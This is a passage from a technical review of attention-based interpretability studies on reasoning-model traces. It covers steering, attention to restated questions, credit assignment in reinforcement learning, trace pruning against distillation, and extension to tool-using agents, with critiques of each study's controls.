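centroid[i] = Σ position[j] × weight[i, j], summing over all trace tokens j,

where position runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end. If an answer token puts a quarter of its rescaled weight a quarter of the way through the trace and the rest three quarters of the way through, its centroid is 0.625. A token that splits its attention between the first and last lines has a centroid of 0.5, although it attends to nothing in the middle.

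On GSM8K, as the model writes a correct answer, the centroid of its attention moves steadily forward through the trace, and its attention keeps returning to a few places, such as constraints, plans and conclusions. Chen and colleagues find the trace tokens with the most attention by adding up each token's weights from all the answer tokens and keeping the top 10%. This is the nearest equivalent to a receiver-head score, but it doesn't measure a token's effect on the rest of the trace.

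Three people judged whether the attention followed this pattern in 200 randomly chosen solutions from R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They found it in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 wrong ones, and disagreed about the other three. In a second sample with 50 of each, they found it in 48 correct solutions and 4 wrong ones.

This association is strong, but it may reflect the structure of the trace more than how the model reads it. A written answer to a school problem usually repeats the steps in order, so if the trace is orderly, the centroid moves forward almost by default. Wrong answers often follow muddled traces with several abandoned attempts. The annotators also sorted solutions into categories that combined the pattern with correctness, so they may have known which solutions were wrong.

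Chen and colleagues use the scores for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text. They select correct solutions with orderly attention and wrong solutions without it, and use the difference between the two groups' average activations as the vector. Accuracy rises by up to 2.6 points on three sets of mathematics problems and by up to 6.6 points, or four problems, on AIME 2024 and 2025.

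Most of the largest gain on GSM8K comes from steering itself. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores 85.8% without steering, 87.5% with a standard steering method that uses no attention scores, and 88.4% with the attention-based version. The last increase is about 12 of the 1,319 test questions, and it may not come entirely from the attention scores, because the attention-based version also steers the trace and the answer separately. Steering only the answer gave 86.6%, so better reading of a finished trace seems to help only a little.

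### The restated question at the start

Hao and colleagues find a restatement of the question in 71 to 86% of GSM8K traces from three open reasoning models. They estimate where it ends with a small classifier, then calculate the share of attention it receives:

share = (1/n) Σ A(t, s), summing over all n trace tokens t and all restatement tokens s,

where A(t, s) is the average attention weight across all heads in a layer. Because the formula adds up the weights on the restatement instead of averaging them, a longer restatement collects more.

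In layers 7 to 18 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the restatement of the question gets 14.5% of the attention in correct traces and 11.6% in wrong ones. The original question in the prompt gets 12.2% and 11.5%, a much smaller gap. Hao and colleagues conclude that restating the question refocuses the model's attention, mainly in the middle layers. The concentration in the middle layers is doubtful, because the restatement's gap in standard deviations is nearly the same in the early (0.82), middle (0.83) and late (0.83) layers.

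A bigger problem is that attention to the restatement depends on trace length. If every token spread its attention evenly over the trace so far, an average restatement of 219 tokens would get 73% of the attention in a 600-token trace and 55% in a 1,000-token trace. So if wrong traces tended to be longer, they would show less attention to the restatement even with no refocusing. The gap between correct and wrong traces remains when the published checks replace the estimated restatement with the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens, but this doesn't control for the length of the whole trace. It is also unclear why, averaged over all layers, the first 128 tokens of a correct trace get 20.5% of the attention while the whole restatement, which is usually longer, gets 10.6%. The two calculations must differ in some other way.

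Hao and colleagues also took wrong traces without a restatement, cut them off halfway, and let the model continue either directly or after the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". The phrase raised accuracy from 15.9% to 26.2% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 21.3% to 29.3% in Qwen3-8B, but made no difference in the base version of Qwen3-8B. Prompting a reasoning model to return to the question seems to help, but the experiment doesn't test a restatement at the start, show that attention caused the gain, or compare the phrase with an unrelated one of the same length.

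Resampling the opening sentences of the trace would be a direct test. Bogdan and colleagues found moderately high counterfactual importance for problem setup, the label that covers restatements, which gives some independent support for the idea that restatements matter.

### Sentences that people marked in a story

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning to answer questions about what story characters believe or want. In one story, Sophie leaves a room before Frank moves an onion, and the question is whether she thinks the onion is still in its original place. The researchers wanted to know whether the model attends to the facts that determine the answer.

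Three doctoral students read 100 examples and marked the smallest set of sentences in each that was sufficient to determine the answer. The researchers kept the sentences that at least two students had marked, then ranked each story's sentences by the attention they received while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. In 89% of cases, the top three sentences included all the kept sentences, or were all kept sentences if there were more than three.

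Chance would rarely produce this result when a story has several marked sentences. In a ten-sentence story, three random picks would include a single marked sentence 30% of the time and both of two marked sentences 7% of the time. However, Zhong and colleagues report the figure only for the trained model, not the untrained one, so it doesn't show that training improved the model's attention, though their plots for individual stories suggest it did. Always choosing the last three sentences, or the three longest, would be another useful baseline.

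The marked sentences are in the prompt, so the 89% is not direct evidence about finding pivotal sentences in a trace. The method would also be hard to apply to traces. People can identify the facts in a story that an answer depends on, but if they followed the same instruction for a trace, they would mark what the finished argument needs and miss turning points like sentence 13 of the hexadecimal trace.

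### Assigning credit during training

Reinforcement learning usually gives every token in an answer the same credit. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of worse ones less likely. Tokens in a routine sum therefore get as much credit as tokens in the sentence that introduces the right method. Attention scores can be used to divide the credit unevenly with little computation.

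*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses two token-level scores. Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) measures how far back a token's attention reaches within a limited window. Future attention influence (FAI) is the average attention a token receives from later tokens, so it is close to a token-level version of the vertical attention score. The paper describes a recurring pattern in which the model looks far back at a "preplan" token and then writes an "anchor" token that organizes the text after it. Three variants of its training method give these tokens more credit, and the paper reports consistent gains on reasoning tasks.

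*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) estimates which tokens carry the most information to the final answer. It runs each sampled response through the model once more and averages the attention maps from the middle third of the layers. The GRPO loss then multiplies each token's credit by a factor:

credit[i, t] = γ[i, t] × advantage[i],

where advantage[i] measures how much better response i did than the rest of its group. If γ is 2 for 100 tokens in a 1,000-token response and 1 for the others, those 100 tokens get 18% of the total credit instead of 10%.

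The same factor applies when the answer is wrong, which is a weakness because attention doesn't distinguish sentences that helped from sentences that hurt. Suppose the model in the hexadecimal trace had answered 20. Sentence 34 gives the correct formula for the number of bits and receives a lot of attention, so training could penalize it more than the sentences that caused the error. Over many responses, the formula should also appear in successful traces and regain its credit, but the misplaced penalties add noise to training.

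Resampling can give a signed estimate instead. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes VinePPO, which samples several continuations from a point in the response and credits that point with the response's actual reward minus the continuations' average reward. If 80% of continuations succeed but the response fails, the credit is −0.8. The survey notes that on GSM8K and MATH, VinePPO beat its PPO baselines, which train a second network to predict the reward.

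Attention scores take far less compute than this. But even if using them gave better accuracy than uniform credit, that wouldn't show that the high-attention tokens are the pivotal ones, because concentrating credit on any small set of tokens might help. A fair comparison would give the same extra credit to randomly chosen tokens, or to tokens in the same positions in other responses.

### Deleting high-scoring sentences from a teacher's traces

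*Hiding in Plain Sight* uses receiver-head scores to make a model's traces less useful for training copies. The method deletes up to k sentences from each finished trace, with k between 5 and 30, in this order:

1. Uncertainty management
2. Planning
3. Self-checking
4. Everything else except problem setup and the final answer

Within each group, it deletes the sentences with the highest receiver-head scores first. The teacher's answers don't change, because the deletion happens after it has finished.

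With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, students trained on the shortened traces did worse on GSM8K, and two of the three also did worse on MATH. The third, Llama 3.2 1B, showed no meaningful change on MATH, perhaps because its accuracy was already very low. Where accuracy fell, it fell further with more deletions. Deletion also lowered accuracy on another set of mathematics problems with a larger teacher, Gemma 3 12B. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, deletion didn't lower any of the three students' accuracy. The abstract's claim that the method works "consistently" across these datasets is therefore too strong.

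The attention score has a limited role in choosing which sentences to delete. At k = 10 on MATH, the method removes 283 tokens per trace, or 21.7%, which implies about 45 sentences in a full trace. If the label shares from the Bogdan study apply, about six of those express doubt and seven are plans. The method would delete all six doubts and then four of the seven plans, so attention would decide only which three plans remain. On GSM8K, the number of deleted tokens rises only from 422 at k = 20 to 437 at k = 30, which suggests that most traces have run out of sentences to delete by then, so the order of deletion hardly matters.

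The method also puts a sentence's label ahead of its score, even for some of the highest-scoring sentences. In the paper's count, active computation is the most common type among the ten highest-scoring sentences in each trace, yet the method deletes computation only after the first three groups. For that count, the paper labels sentences by searching for words such as "alternatively" and "wait", and computation is the default label. If the deletion step uses the same rule, much of it is just removing sentences that contain those words.

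An additional experiment compares the method with deleting random sentences, using one teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the only student. According to the plot's caption, random deletion had a substantially lower impact. In the accompanying text, however, "the distillation performance gap" is described as minimal as the amount of deleted text varies, with no figures or explanation of which gap is meant. The caption is more likely to be right, since the main text cites the experiment as support for the method.

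Even on that reading, the random-deletion control can't show that the attention scores matter, because it ignores both the labels and the scores. A difference could come entirely from the labels, since students may learn less from traces that lack plans and doubts. Isolating the effect of the scores would require a control that deletes the same number of sentences from each label, chosen at random. A further condition could delete the highest-scoring sentences whatever their label.

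The experiment also measures what helps a student learn, which may differ from what affected the teacher's answer. For example, a plan could be useful for training even if the teacher would have reached the same answer without it.

### Traces that use tools

None of the attention studies above scores traces from agents, which alternate between reasoning and calling tools such as a command line. It is therefore unclear whether receiver heads would pick out an agent's pivotal steps. The method would need several changes, mainly because tool outputs are long passages that the model did not write.

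Tokens in a tool output attend to earlier text, as all tokens do. If a trace has 40 sentences of reasoning and 400 lines of logs, the logs could supply about ten elevenths of an earlier sentence's vertical attention score. The score should probably average only attention from text the model wrote. The four-sentence gap should also count only the model's own sentences, because otherwise a few lines of output would make the thought right after a tool call count as distant from it.

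Tool outputs are also poor units for scoring, because averaging over tokens penalizes long passages. If ten tokens in a 500-token file receive weights of 0.03 each and the rest receive nothing, the file's average is 0.0006. Splitting the file into lines would solve this, but splitting it at terminal punctuation could leave the entire file as one sentence.

Shan and colleagues provide the closest evidence on long passages. They asked models to count records hidden in prompts of about 10,000 tokens. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B list the records in a trace, some heads attend mainly to the next record just before the model writes it. A record the model uses only once would get a low vertical attention score. If one of 40 later sentences puts half its attention on the record and the others put none, the average is 0.0125. For agents, the highest attention from any one later sentence might be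 a useful second score.

Kurtosis could also select the wrong heads. For models that answer without a trace, Shan and colleagues score each head by

B = M × e^H / N,

where M is the head's total attention to the N records and e^H, the exponential of the entropy, is the effective number of records it attends to. A head that spreads 0.6 of its attention evenly over six of ten records scores 0.36, and one that puts all 0.6 on a single record scores 0.06. Kurtosis, which favors concentration, ranks them the other way round. Removing the 32 heads with the highest B from Qwen3-8B changed its count by 54.5% of the true number on average, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. Heads that gather information from many places can therefore matter a great deal, at least in this task.

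Resampling becomes harder too. If the model replaces a sentence and then runs a different command, researchers need the output of a command that isn't in the original trace. They have to restore the files, programs and databases to their state at that point and continue from there. This is feasible for coding tasks in an isolated environment, where they can save a copy after every step. It may be impossible for a live website, and repeating an action such as sending an email could do harm. A language model could invent the missing outputs, but the result would then depend partly on how well it imitates the tools.

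A tool output has no natural replacement either, since the agent didn't choose its words. Researchers could substitute a different search result, but the measured importance would depend on which one they picked.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that, even for a trace made only of text, feeding the saved text back into a model may not match resuming the original computation. It recommends measuring how much repeated runs vary when nothing has changed. An agent's tools add more variation, and a sentence's effect would have to exceed this baseline variation to count as pivotal.

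Researchers can compute attention scores and run suppression with only the saved transcript and the model's weights, without replaying the environment. Memory is a tighter constraint on long transcripts, since the full attention weights for a single 40-head layer would take up 800 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. Coding tasks would be a sensible place to start, because researchers could restore the environment and check the attention scores against resampling.
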